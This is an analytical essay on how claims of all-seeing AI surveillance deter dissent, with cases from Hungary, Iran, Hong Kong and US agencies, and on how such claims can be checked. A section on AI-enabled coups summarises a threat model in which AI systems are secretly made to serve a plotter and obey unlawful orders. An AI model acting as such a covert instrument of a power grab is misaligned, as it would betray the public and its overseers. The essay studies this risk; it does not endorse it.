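Anastasopoulos summarises the "panopticon bluff" in the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, an article about his research with Lian. AI's real power for authoritarian leaders, he says, often lies in the perception that the system sees everything, and "that perception is a bluff". Anastasopoulos and Lian call the discontent that fear conceals a "hidden debt". The more a state advertises that it sees everything, the more it loses when people find out that it does not.

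Their argument rests on preference falsification, in which people hide their private views under pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, a CIA study judged that the shah of Iran was very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive.

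In Kuran's model, each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition. People weigh the rewards and penalties of each side, which depend on how many others support it, against the discomfort of hiding what they really think. Those who dislike the government most need to see the fewest others speak out before they do. Once they speak out, the opposition looks larger, so people with milder objections join, and then people with even milder ones.

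In one version of the model, the whole population initially supports the government in public. The tipping point is an expectation that 20 per cent of the population will side with the opposition. If people come to expect 15 per cent, support for the opposition falls back to zero, but if they expect 25 per cent, it grows until everyone has switched. Nobody can identify the tipping point from the unanimous public support beforehand. In another version, a fifth of the population wants the opposition's full programme, but nobody says so because each person would be the first.

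A surveillance bluff could keep such a population from openly opposing the government until the bluff is exposed. Kuran thinks the French and Iranian revolutions began largely because the rulers eased repression, which made it safer to join the opposition. People who discover that the cameras are not connected should also feel safer, even if the government has changed nothing.

However, a government can survive even when people discover that it was bluffing. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019), which tested Kuran's theory with computer simulations, starts from the observation that revolutionary cascades are possible but rare. In many populations in Kuran's model, no change of expectations could start a cascade, because too few people privately want change or because the penalties for opposing the government are still too severe. In January 2026 millions of Iranians marched despite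 the cameras, and the government survived by shooting protesters.

Iran is also a poor fit for the claim about misled rulers. Its Supreme National Security Council suspended the new hijab law because it feared unrest, so at least some leaders knew how people felt. They could see that many women were going out with their hair uncovered. A successful bluff hides discontent from a ruler, but Iran's bluff over headscarves had mostly failed. China before the protests of November 2022 may be a better example, although local officials who hide bad news from Beijing could have misled its leaders even if there had been no cameras.

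Working surveillance can show rulers some of what people no longer say in public. For example, a government that reads private messages may learn that its supporters are pretending. Merely claiming to read them frightens people into silence without giving the government any such information.

Xu's experiment raises a different doubt about how much hidden resentment surveillance creates. Surveillance by people made the students trust each other less and think the regime less legitimate. Digital surveillance deterred protest about as well, but it reduced trust only slightly and had no statistically significant effect on how legitimate they thought the regime was. Xu's explanation is that digital surveillance does not require friends and neighbours to inform on each other. If so, rulers who rely on it may create less resentment than those who rely on informers. But students who fear surveillance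 might hesitate to tell a researcher that they think the regime illegitimate, so the experiment could have missed some of the resentment that Kuran's theory predicts.

### Whether a few punishments can keep a bluff alive

A government can answer that it only needs to punish enough people to keep the rest guessing. The learning model partly supports this. In the model, one punishment outweighs four unpunished acts, so a bluff could keep working if police punished about one in every five acts that people saw.

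Few governments could punish so large a share of a common offence, but people are more likely to hear about the punishments than the unpunished acts, because arrests make the news and uneventful posts do not. If the woman in the example hears about one punishment and no unpunished acts, her belief in the claim rises from 40 to 94 per cent. In the visa case, the public saw a video of Rümeysa Öztürk's arrest but never saw the thousands of students whose posts led to nothing. In Tehran, unpunished acts were easier to see than punishments, because anyone could pass dozens of bareheaded women on the way to work and might rarely see police seize a car.

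A careful listener would discount the news. Suppose 50 people have acted. Even if the claim is false and police catch only 2 per cent, they have a 64 per cent chance of having caught somebody. If she knows that police publicise every success, hearing that they have punished at least one person should multiply her odds that the claim is true by about 1.6, not 25. Most people probably do not reason this way. They seldom know how many others have acted, and a video of an arrest is easier to remember than a percentage.

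Game theorists have also found that deterrence depends on what people can find out. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* models people who can take a resource from its owner, who then either fights back or gives it up. Deterrence can often develop if they know only what the owner did last time, but it breaks down if they can learn exactly how likely the owner is to fight. A resource owner is simpler than a state, but the result suggests why an occasional, well-publicised arrest can deter more people than an honest statement of how rarely arrests happen.

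A few punishments can also turn an exaggerated claim into a realistic one. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009), the crime policy scholar Mark Kleiman summarises a model he developed with Beau Kilmer, in which a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect if it moves a population from widespread rule-breaking to very little. Police who can handle 100 cases a week pose little danger to 2,000 offenders, but if there are only 110, they can catch nearly all of them. Police can achieve the same effect without extra officers by concentrating on a small group and moving on once it has stopped offending.

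Authorities may pursue organisers because deterring them could prevent a march, leaving police with no crowd to identify. Hungarian prosecutors charged the mayor of Budapest and the organiser of the Pécs march but left the marchers alone. Those charges came after both marches had taken place, so we can't tell from them whether charging organisers prevents marches.

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, by Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, uses a model to show that a government can silence any population without punishing anyone if people fully believe its threats. The government does this by tolerating nothing, observing everything and threatening a penalty so severe that nobody dares to dissent. A bluffing government, however, cannot take that belief for granted.

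The model was also used to simulate an authority that starts with moderate policies and adjusts them by trial and error, keeping a change only if it lowers the combined cost of dissent and of punishing people. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority first became more tolerant, because punishing nearly everyone would have cost too much. Later it tightened its rules gradually, and people gave up a little dissent at a time. Whether such an authority ends up suppressing dissent, and how long this takes, depends heavily on how willing people are to bear punishment early on.

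Hungary and Iran fit that result, because the authorities in both countries faced too many people to punish. A few real punishments can sustain a bluff while defiance is rare or hard to see. Once defiance is common and public, the government must either punish a very large number of people or visibly back down.

### Whether force does the work

A rival view is that people fear prison, deportation and gunfire, and that the claim about AI adds little. An experiment with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe shows that fear can reduce dissent even when people are not told about a new surveillance system. *The Psychology of State Repression* (2018) describes how participants were randomly assigned either an exercise that made them mildly afraid or a neutral one. An earlier summary, Stanford FSI's *Psychology of Political Risk in Autocracy* (2016), reports that the fear exercise reduced a behavioural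 measure of dissent by 14 to 23 per cent and made people more pessimistic and more averse to risk.

People are deterred when p × s > b, where p is the chance of detection as they see it, s is the severity of the punishment and b is the benefit of acting. An AI claim raises p and force raises s, so it is hard to separate their effects. A claim deters nobody if detection has no consequences, and it deters more people when the consequences are severe. The rival view, that force explains the deterrence, is more plausible for well-known activists, whose p is already close to 1, than for an obscure student.

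A claim about surveillance can have some effect on behaviour without a new example of punishment. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan and reminded a random group that the government might be able to see what they did online. The reminder made people about 3 percentage points less likely to answer sensitive questions. The drop was about 6 points among those who followed foreign media and about 1 point among the rest.

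That is a small effect, though skipping a survey question also takes very little effort. The people who reacted most were probably those who knew most about repression. In January 2022, less than two years before the survey, the Kazakh government had put down mass protests in which hundreds of people died. Respondents already knew about the use of force, so the reminder did not have to mention it. Karpa also assured another group that encryption protected their answers, which had no detectable effect.

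In China, some of the best evidence points to a third explanation, that the software helps police find people and stop them. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used 8.2 million street-level photographs to map cameras in Chinese cities and compared the map with the locations of 136,330 protests. Cities whose police had more facial recognition had fewer protests. The number of cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras discouraged protest within 200 metres, though some protests may have moved a few streets away.

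The paper attributes the larger effect of facial recognition to police who identify organisers and intervene before a protest grows. This explanation agrees with Beraja and colleagues' earlier study of police purchases and counts against Anastasopoulos's view that the power lies mainly in perception. But neither study measured what residents had heard about the software, and cities that buy facial recognition may also arrest more people for other reasons.

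### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An experiment could separately vary what participants read about surveillance and about punishment. One group would read that software checks everyone's posts, a second that human analysts do, and a third would read nothing about checking. Half of each group would also read about a real person whom the government had punished for a post. Researchers would then ask participants how likely they thought detection was and how many others they expected to speak out, and give them a real chance to sign a petition. If the claim about AI matters, people who read about software should sign less often than those who read about analysts, even without the story of a punishment. If force is the main deterrent, the story should account for most of the difference in signing, regardless of what participants read about checking.

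Kallis, in *Surveillance Technology and Political Mobilization in Hybrid Regimes*, has designed part of such a test in Serbia, an electoral autocracy with active protest movements and little political violence. Participants read about surveillance that is either digital or physical, and that covers either everyone or selected targets. Kallis expects targeted surveillance to deter people more. The design can show whether digital surveillance frightens people more than physical surveillance does, but it does not vary punishment, so it cannot show how much the fear depends on force.

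Experiments of this kind measure small acts, because researchers cannot ethically expose people to arrest. To study protests, they could use the timing of announcements, since police forces often announce a system months before it works, and others switch one on without telling anyone. A study could compare protests in cities that had announced a system but did not yet have one, cities that had one in secret, cities that had announced one and had it, and cities with neither an announcement nor a system. Fewer protests after an announcement alone would be evidence that the bluff works, while fewer after a secret purchase would be evidence that the software itself helps police. If protests fell only after arrests, whatever police had announced or bought, fear of force would be the better explanation.

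The researchers would also need to record how often police arrested people in each city and what residents had heard. In Hungary, more than three months passed between the law and the march, with no fines for attending Pride, but nobody surveyed residents during that time about whether they expected the cameras to identify them.

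## How a claim can be checked, and what disclosure does

Before the 2025 march in Budapest, a woman who wanted to know whether the new cameras would identify her needed to find out whether the system existed, whether it worked at the scale the government claimed, whether officials used it, and, if they did, on whom. Each of these four questions needs its own kind of evidence, and answering one reveals little about the others.

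| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system exist? | Contracts, budgets, inspections, leaked documents | Whether it works and whether anyone has switched it on |
| Does it work at the claimed scale? | Tests with similar images and a database of similar size | How often officials use it |
| Do officials use it? | Logs of searches, sworn testimony from operators | What other offices do with other systems |
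| On whom? | Case files, notices to the people affected, evidence that a court orders the state to hand over | People whose files nobody has asked for |

In the American visa case, contracts showed which software the State Department had bought, but only sworn testimony showed how analysts had found their targets.

Each kind of evidence has its own weaknesses. A good test result can mislead, because a system that matches mugshots well may do badly with street footage. Witnesses under oath risk punishment for lying, but they can swear only to what they know. Leaks can reveal what official channels have missed. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, lists systems that legislators learned of only through leaks, including Quiet Skies, an American programme that secretly scored the risk posed by air travellers. But a leaked plan may describe a system that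 nobody finished.

### Why absence is harder to prove

A single record can prove that a database exists, but proving that there is no database requires searching everywhere a record could be. Suppose there is an even chance that an agency keeps a list of protesters, and that the list, if it exists, is equally likely to be in any of ten computer systems. Inspectors who search four systems and find nothing should lower their estimate of the chance that the list exists only from 50 to about 38 per cent. If they search nine and find nothing, the chance is still about 9 per cent.

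Officials can also deny a narrower claim than the one people are asking about. ICE's denial that it had a separate protester database did not rule out keeping the same information in its ordinary systems. When Senator Edward Markey asked about a "domestic terrorists" database, ICE's May 2026 reply addressed one particular list, saying that ICE does not approve additions to the Terrorist Screening Dataset, which several agencies maintain. Joffe-Block reports that Representative Maxwell Frost had asked all of DHS about alleged watchlists with code names such as Bluekey and Grapevine, but only ICE answered, and only for itself.

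Markey and Frost (2026) wrote to DHS again in July. They suspected that ICE had relabelled a list of protesters as a list of people who threatened officers, though they had no direct proof. This time they asked about any "database, list, or record" of people engaged in protest, anywhere in the department, and about people whom officials had recorded as safety threats without accusing them of a crime. These questions are harder to evade because they concern what the records contain, whatever the department calls them.

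Even a complete and honest denial can go out of date, because a government can buy next year what it lacks today.

### Hong Kong's smart lampposts

In the summer of 2019, while masked crowds protested in Hong Kong, the government was installing "smart" lampposts with cameras, Bluetooth and sensors for traffic and pollution. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported in July that three functions would stay disabled because of public concern, including one that used licence plates to detect types of car. An official promised to publish the location, specifications and functions of every lamppost, and the government said none had facial recognition.

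On 24 August protesters sawed through a lamppost, pulled it down with ropes and searched inside it for evidence of surveillance, according to the South China Morning Post. CNN (2019) reported that they damaged 19 others. That night the Hong Kong government repeated in *Government response to protests in Kowloon* (2019) that the lampposts had no facial recognition function.

No public evidence contradicts that denial. Stuart Hargreaves, a law professor in Hong Kong, told CNN that nothing showed the lampposts were a cover for more surveillance, and that fear of them reflected a wider fear about civil liberties. But taking a lamppost apart could not rule out facial recognition, because the software might run somewhere else. An anonymous researcher who had analysed the components told the South China Morning Post that facial recognition "can run on any video with sufficient resolution". The government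 promised to delete the raw data and not to send footage to others for facial recognition, but protesters could not check whether it kept those promises.

The activist Joshua Wong asked whether the government could ensure that it would never add facial recognition. No inspection in 2019 could have settled that. By 2025 the city's security chief had told lawmakers that AI already in use on crowds and licence plates would "naturally be applied to people", as The Star's *HK to install surveillance cameras with AI facial recognition* (2025) reports. In November 2026 police switched on facial recognition across SmartView, a camera network they had begun in 2024. People therefore had reason to worry about what the city's cameras might become, though this does not show that officials lied about the lampposts, which were a separate project.

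In March 2020, an expert committee suggested a better form of reassurance, according to the Hong Kong government's *Government releases Multi-functional Smart Lampposts Technical Advisory Ad Hoc Committee Report*. It recommended publishing every decision on new functions, hiring independent reviewers and replacing the cameras with more privacy-friendly technology. Replacing the cameras would have been the most convincing step, because a government can quietly change a policy or update software but would have to return to each lamppost to put a camera back.

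### American inventories of AI

A 2020 presidential order requires US federal agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI. An archived version of DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* describes each tool, its techniques and its stage of development. Several tools were only at the "initiation" stage, and DHS marked one text-analysis program as no longer in use. If an official had claimed that one of these tools was already in use, entries like these could show that the claim was exaggerated.

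The inventories are much less useful for finding a hidden system. The order covers only "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses, so a tool that isn't listed may still exist. Entries can also appear late. FedScoop reports that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, about a year before the inventory showed it in use.

An agency can also meet the formal requirements without revealing how well a system works. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), the Government Accountability Office found the required information in DHS's January 2026 inventory, but the entries gave little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have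 not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

DHS has considerable freedom in how it applies the rules to itself. Just Security describes a border tool whose purpose is to help find and detain people. The department nevertheless classed it as having no impact on rights because an agent reviews its output. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a DHS policy from October 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses.

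Agencies can also remove entries. In July 2026 the Christian Science Monitor reported that the Department of Health and Human Services' entry for an AI immigration tool had vanished from a government website after the newspaper asked about it. *A US agency listed an AI immigration tool online* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, quotes the article, in which legal experts, including former agency officials, called the removal potentially illegal. A lawyer at EPIC said the department appeared to be "trying to hide something". The department might instead have abandoned the tool or listed it by mistake, and readers cannot tell the reason from the deletion alone. To notice such changes, outsiders have to save their own copies of the entries.

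### Registers in Europe and China

The EU AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, and the public will be able to search most of it. Police, migration and border systems go into a separate section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. Entries in that section omit the description of a system's data and how it works. They also omit the instructions for use, where the Act requires suppliers to state how accurate a system is.

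A regulator could learn from this section that police have a system they never mentioned in public, if someone registered it. The entry alone would not let the regulator test claims about the system's accuracy, and citizens could not see the entry. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security. It requires the Commission to publish annual reports, based on national totals, on police use of real-time biometric identification in public places. Those totals could show that a heavily advertised system is hardly used.

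China has a register with a different purpose, which is to help the state supervise companies. Since March 2022, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, its internet regulator has required large platforms to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. A resident of Zhengzhou can't use these filings to find out what the police can do with a camera.

### Requests for records

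In January 2026 Tom Homan, President Trump's "border czar", said on Fox News that he was pushing for a database of people who interfere with immigration operations. The free-speech group FIRE then sent DHS and ICE four records requests. Agencies normally have 20 working days to decide whether to comply, but all four requests were still pending on 19 May, and FIRE sued that week, according to Reason's *Is the DHS Tracking ICE Critics?* (2026).

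Unlike most of these instruments, a records request could expose an empty threat. FIRE asked for records of the database itself, training materials, messages to vendors and any legal advice about the database. A real database would probably produce several of these kinds of records, so a thorough search that found none would be good evidence of a bluff.

A thorough search and an honest answer are hard to get. Agencies can delay, black out passages or refuse to confirm or deny that records exist. They may also read a request narrowly, so its wording matters. In a complaint that Democracy Forward (2026) published, The Intercept says it asked ICE and CBP for policies on recording people "protesting, recording, or otherwise present" near enforcement actions. That wording would cover an observer whom officials had never called a protester. CREW (2026), a watchdog group, filed a similar suit in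 March.

The observers' lawsuit in Maine has revealed more, because the government had to hand over messages and provide a witness. EPIC's *Records Reveal How Homeland Security Agents Surveilled ICE Protesters* (2026) describes a similar suit that the group and three legal observers filed in July, alleging a secret policy of keeping records on protesters. But such lawsuits need plaintiffs who already know that the state has noticed them.

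### Independent audits

An auditor with full access could expose both hidden use and exaggerated claims. She could run photographs of known people through a face recognition system, count the errors and compare the results with what officials had told the public. She could also check the search logs to see how often officers used the system and on whom.

Barez and colleagues want researchers to develop logs that are harder to falsify. Each time the software produced a result, the log would add a zero-knowledge proof, which confirms a statement mathematically without revealing the private data behind it. Journalists and campaigners could then check whether an agency was following its own rules. They acknowledge that current methods are brittle. Even a perfect log would cover only its own system, so it would not record a search that an officer ran on copied footage with other software.

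A government that is bluffing also has little reason to let an auditor in. Anastasopoulos and Lian recommend auditing and inspection "where feasible", a condition that excludes most of the authoritarian states they write about. In those states, outsiders have to rely on procurement notices, leaks and what happens to people.

### When silence is bad news

A refusal to publish can be informative. Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed why buyers should be suspicious of a seller who could prove that a product is good but stays silent.

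Suppose five companies sell facial recognition, and their systems correctly identify 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of faces. Each company can publish a certified test result or say nothing, but it cannot fake a result. If they all say nothing, a buyer expects the average, 50 per cent, so the two best companies gain by publishing. The buyer then expects 30 per cent from the remaining three, so the company at 50 publishes as well. That lowers the expectation for the last two to 20 per cent, and the company at 30 publishes. Only the worst company stays silent, and the buyer can infer that its system identifies 10 per cent of faces.

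This result assumes that the buyer knows each company has a test result and wants to look accurate. It also assumes that publishing costs almost nothing and that the buyer can trust the certificate.

These assumptions often don't hold for police surveillance. The Hungarian authorities refused to reveal how accurate their facial recognition was, but that does not necessarily mean it was inaccurate. The police kept no count of wrongful identifications, so they may not have known how often the system was wrong in practice. A force with an excellent system might also refuse, to avoid helping people evade it.

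It is also not always clear what police want people to believe about their software. A force that hopes to deter a march benefits if its software seems powerful, so its silence suggests that the software is weak. If a force is accused of mass surveillance, it would rather its software seemed weak, and silence suggests the opposite. The Hungarian police were in both positions at once, so their silence could suggest either.

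The argument fails completely when nobody can prove anything. Without certificates, the company at 10 per cent can advertise 90 per cent as easily as the company that achieves it. Similarly, an agency with no secret list of protesters cannot prove that it has none, and can only issue the same denial as an agency that has one. It is therefore reasonable to distrust a police force that boasts about its cameras and withholds existing test results, but the economists' result cannot be used to tell whether a secret list exists.

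### The problem with publicity

Warning people about a surveillance system may spread fear of it, as news of the Snowden disclosures seems to have done. But keeping quiet can leave an abuse in place. The bank depositors in Henan got their green health codes back after national press coverage.

Publicity is easiest to justify when it can lead someone to stop an abuse, as it did in Henan, at least for a while. Publicising a rumour about what a system might be able to do is harder to justify, because it gives readers something to fear without identifying anyone who could fix the problem.

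A warning is also less likely to spread needless fear if it separates the four questions. In April 2025 CBP published documents about its AI tools for scanning social media, 404 Media reports. That same week DHS announced that it would screen immigrants' posts for antisemitism. A different agency, USCIS, was doing that screening, and CBP told 404 Media that it did not use either tool for vetting, but readers could easily have connected the two announcements. CBP's denial also needs checking. Still, reporting that officials have bought a tool, but that nobody has shown they use it on students, is more accurate and probably less frightening than reporting that AI is reading students' posts.

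Accurate numbers do not reassure everybody, and they can deter some people from protesting. A woman who fears losing her job may stay home from a march if she thinks her chance of being identified is above 2 per cent, while someone who risks only a small fine might accept 10 per cent. Suppose campaigners prove that a system said to identify everyone identifies only 5 per cent of marchers. The person risking a fine may now go, but the woman will stay home. If she had previously guessed 1 per cent, she would have gone had the campaigners not published the true figure.

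Reminding people of a risk may also frighten them more than an accurate number reassures them, as seems to have happened with the audit letters in Uruguay. A leaflet from a civil liberties group might have a different effect, because it is less threatening than a letter from a tax authority.

### Publicising failures

Anastasopoulos and Lian want civil society groups to explain repeatedly what AI surveillance cannot do and to publicise its failures, such as mistaken identifications and the red health codes in Henan. They expect this to reduce fear and encourage people to find ways around the system. They cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it.

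That research supports their proposal only weakly, because people can ignore a forecasting program they distrust, but a protester cannot ignore a police match she thinks is wrong. Her reaction should also depend on the type of error. If the software misses most of the people police are looking for, she has less to fear from marching. If it often matches the wrong person, she may fear it more, whether she marches or not. She might then decide that staying at home offers little protection, or try to avoid all official attention.

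Officials in Henan deliberately misused a health code system that did what they wanted, so the episode is a poor example of a technical failure. Publicising it showed people that the system had been used dishonestly and that officials could confine a named person by changing a database entry.

Publicity about failures can also falsely reassure people. An Iranian woman who read in 2023 that police probably could not recognise her face would have been correctly informed, but by 2025 they had other ways to trace her. Someone who relies on outdated reassurance may go to prison.

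The proposal is still worth adopting in a more careful form. A useful report of a failure would give the date, the task and the conditions, for example that software tested in March could not identify masked people in night-time footage. It would also warn that police may keep the footage and search it later with better software. A protester could use such a report to decide whether to go, though it would be less stirring than calling the state's claim to see everything a fraud.

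### What police can reasonably keep secret

Police have good reason to withhold the names on a watchlist, the positions of covert cameras and the details of a live investigation, because someone planning an attack could use any of these to avoid capture. This does not justify hiding annual totals. A force could publish how many faces it searched, how many alerts were wrong and how many led to an arrest without helping an attacker much.

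Police might argue that an exaggerated reputation prevents violent crime and that publishing accurate error rates would weaken it. They may sometimes be right, since publicity about breath tests seems to have saved lives in Britain. But police cannot direct a reputation only at criminals. A reputation that deters a bomber also deters a woman who wants to attend a lawful march, and she probably has less reason than the bomber to take the risk.

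Police tend to publish figures that promote a system without showing how well it works. By November 2026, Hong Kong police were crediting SmartView's cameras with solving nearly 2,200 cases and producing more than 2,800 arrests, according to Blick's *À Hong Kong, l'IA scrute les visages dans l'espace public* (2026). These totals date from before the force switched on facial recognition across the network, so they provide little evidence of how well the technology works. Future totals would be much more informative if police also published the number of people the software wrongly flags.

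Letting inspectors see the secret details and publish their conclusions is a reasonable compromise, but only if people trust the inspectors. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) argues that disclosure can build confidence only alongside "consistent, meaningful public consultation", and points to large public deliberations about AI in California and Washington, DC. In Hong Kong, critics of the lampposts complained in 2019 that the government had begun installing them without properly consulting the public. The government set up its expert committee that August, the same month that protesters attacked one of the lampposts with a saw.

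## What this changes in accounts of how AI could concentrate power

Research on how AI could help someone take over a state is mostly about what the systems will be able to do. One of the leading accounts is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Davidson, of the research group Forethought, explained its argument in an interview with Filan (2025) on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP.

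Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which a head of state gradually removes the checks on their power, as happened in Venezuela. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Executive coups worry him more, partly because a president who attempts one today needs help from many people, some of whom will refuse.

Sufficiently capable AI could do the jobs of people who carry out a government's orders, and could be less likely to refuse them. In the most extreme case, robots would replace soldiers, and current law might allow a government to program them to obey the head of state. AI systems could also be secretly made to serve a plotter. Davidson thinks controlling perhaps only 10 per cent of them would be enough, as long as the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis. Finally, a group with exclusive access to the strongest models could use them to outmanoeuvre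 its opponents.

Other accounts also start from what AI can do. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that artificial general intelligence could push societies towards despotism by strengthening state surveillance and control. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* describes AI that could convey a president's preferences to every level of government. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses because politicians cannot fully observe what civil servants do, and that AI is making them easier to observe by combining records that used to be kept in separate systems.

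A monitoring system that does not work can still change what an official does if she believes it works, whereas a robot has to work to replace a soldier. None of these accounts gives that possibility much weight. Tech Policy Press' *Anatomy of an AI Coup* comes closer, because it is about officials who justify cutting the government by promising that a chatbot will fix it.

### Coups as coordination problems

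Davidson's explanation of how coups work without AI does rely on people's beliefs. He draws on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. The publisher says the book is based on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants.

Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular side, as people often think. Few officers want to fight their own army, and nobody wants to be on the losing side. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed chose the side that was more likely to win and said their political beliefs had little to do with the choice.

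Coup plotters try to make their victory look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. They seize a radio station and announce that the army is already with them. Davidson describes another tactic from Singh's book, in which the plotters gather the senior commanders and tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup. Nobody objects, and each commander takes the others' silence for support. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest prefers the old government, because the government's supporters don't know they are the majority.

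Beliefs about whether soldiers will obey can also defeat a coup. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his side persuaded the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and cancelled an attack on the parliament.

Singh studied soldiers, who often have to choose within hours. Civil servants facing an executive coup have months, and they usually have no weapons. Like soldiers, though, they are harder to punish when many of them refuse, because a president can easily dismiss one official but not half a department. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) points out that presidential orders often have no real effect until public servants change their behaviour.

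Some resistance requires only one person. Lawfare gives the example of the career civil servant whose disclosure about withheld military aid to Ukraine led to Donald Trump's first impeachment. A whistleblower like that may need to go unnoticed for a while, and a claim that software reads every message makes that seem harder.

### A scenario: the president announces loyalty monitoring

In a hypothetical case, a president unlawfully orders an office of 100 officials to cancel the licences of broadcasters that criticise him. Officials can resist quietly by delaying the paperwork or sending it back with questions. Their colleagues tend to know who is doing this, but their superiors often do not.

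Suppose 100 officials receive an order. Ten would resist even if nobody else did. Another 20 would resist if they saw at least ten colleagues doing so, and 30 more would if they saw at least 30. The other 40 would obey in any case. Once the first ten resist, the 20 join them, and the next 30 join after seeing those 30 resist. With 60 officials resisting, the order fails.

Suppose that a month before the order, the president announces that AI reads officials' messages, tracks their work and scores their loyalty, and that those with low scores will be dismissed. No such system exists, but the officials cannot find this out, because they do not run the servers and software can read a message without altering it.

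The announcement makes resistance look riskier. Ten officials would have resisted alone, but five of them will now resist only if at least ten colleagues do. Nobody else changes their mind, but the five still willing to resist alone are too few to bring in anyone else, so officials carry out the order.

The office could still resist, because 60 officials would hold out if everyone there expected that many to. Officials could most easily form that expectation by discussing the order, but people who think software is reading their messages avoid the subject. Each then sees colleagues quietly obeying and assumes they agree, as the commanders did in Singh's meeting.

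The president then replaces the five who resisted with loyalists. A year later, a newspaper proves that the monitoring system never existed. The five officials who had become too afraid to resist are again willing to do so alone, but those who need to see ten colleagues resist see only five.

| Stage | Would resist alone | Need to see 10 | Need to see 30 | Always obey | Number who resist, if nobody at first expects others to |
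|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| After the announcement | 5 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 5 |
| After loyalists replace the five | 0 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| After the newspaper exposes the bluff | 5 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 5 |

The result depends on the numbers. If 15 officials had been willing to resist alone and five had backed down, the remaining ten would still have been enough to get the rest to join, and the announcement would have failed. The scenario shows that a false claim can stop an office full of people who object to an order from resisting it, but not how often that would happen.

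### What American civil servants heard in 2025

Something like the first half of this scenario may have happened in the United States. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team led by Elon Musk, gained access to computer systems across the federal government while the Trump administration was dismissing thousands of employees. In February, CNN (2025) spoke to more than a dozen federal employees who feared someone was monitoring their messages. It was unclear whether monitoring had changed much, since many programmes to detect leaks dated from the Obama years. The General Services Administration, which handles government procurement, said it had "no plans to surveil employees".

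The rumours changed what people did anyway. One federal worker asked, "Does the truth matter, if everyone believes it?" Some employees turned off their phones at home or stopped discussing work in online chats. Scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped taking meeting notes in Google Docs, and their managers urged them to write offline and post a version without terms such as "climate change".

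In April the rumours became more specific. According to Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, Trump appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told managers that DOGE was using AI to look for language hostile to Trump or Musk, including on Microsoft Teams. They said it was also looking for people whose work did not fit the administration's mission. One manager reportedly warned, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." Reuters could not confirm that any such system was in use.

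Berg and Gedeon report in *Federal Workers Fear Musk’s ‘Efficiency’ Agency Is Using AI to Spy* that EPA managers repeated the warning to their staff at a meeting. A manager at an association of state water officials then emailed colleagues that the EPA was transcribing all phone calls, virtual meetings and calendar entries and feeding them to an AI tool. That manager had seen an AI notetaker listed as a participant in one meeting. This is evidence of transcription, but not of a search for disloyalty.

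According to The Daily Beast's *Musk's DOGE Goons Accused of Using Secret Weapon*, the EPA called the Reuters report "categorically false" and said it was not monitoring or transcribing phone calls, meetings or calendar entries. The denial matches the email almost word for word but omits the written chats that Reuters' sources had also described. In another statement, the agency said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. It did not directly say whether AI was monitoring staff.

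Nearly a year later, the EPA had still not explained in detail how it configured its AI systems or whether it used them in personnel decisions. In March 2026 PEER (2026), a group that supports environmental civil servants, filed requests for the EPA's keyword lists, software settings and any reports scoring employees on measures such as "agency alignment".

Some monitoring of federal workers was real. A former employee of the US Agency for International Development told Berg and Gedeon that the agency's acting head had entered staff's private group chats, and once appeared in a chat with more than 40 contractors. A State Department employee gave them images of software recording individual keystrokes. The department denied monitoring staff for loyalty. Neither case required AI, but both would have made a claim about AI easier to believe.

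Nobody has shown that the EPA appointees were bluffing. They may have been describing a real system or a plan, or repeating a rumour, and some managers may have passed on the warning to protect their staff. The reports also do not show that anyone carried out an order they would otherwise have refused. Employees moved to Signal, made telephone calls and turned on taps to drown out their conversations. They hid their objections rather than giving them up, and dozens talked to journalists. The evidence therefore supports the scenario only as far as officials becoming afraid to talk to each other in writing.

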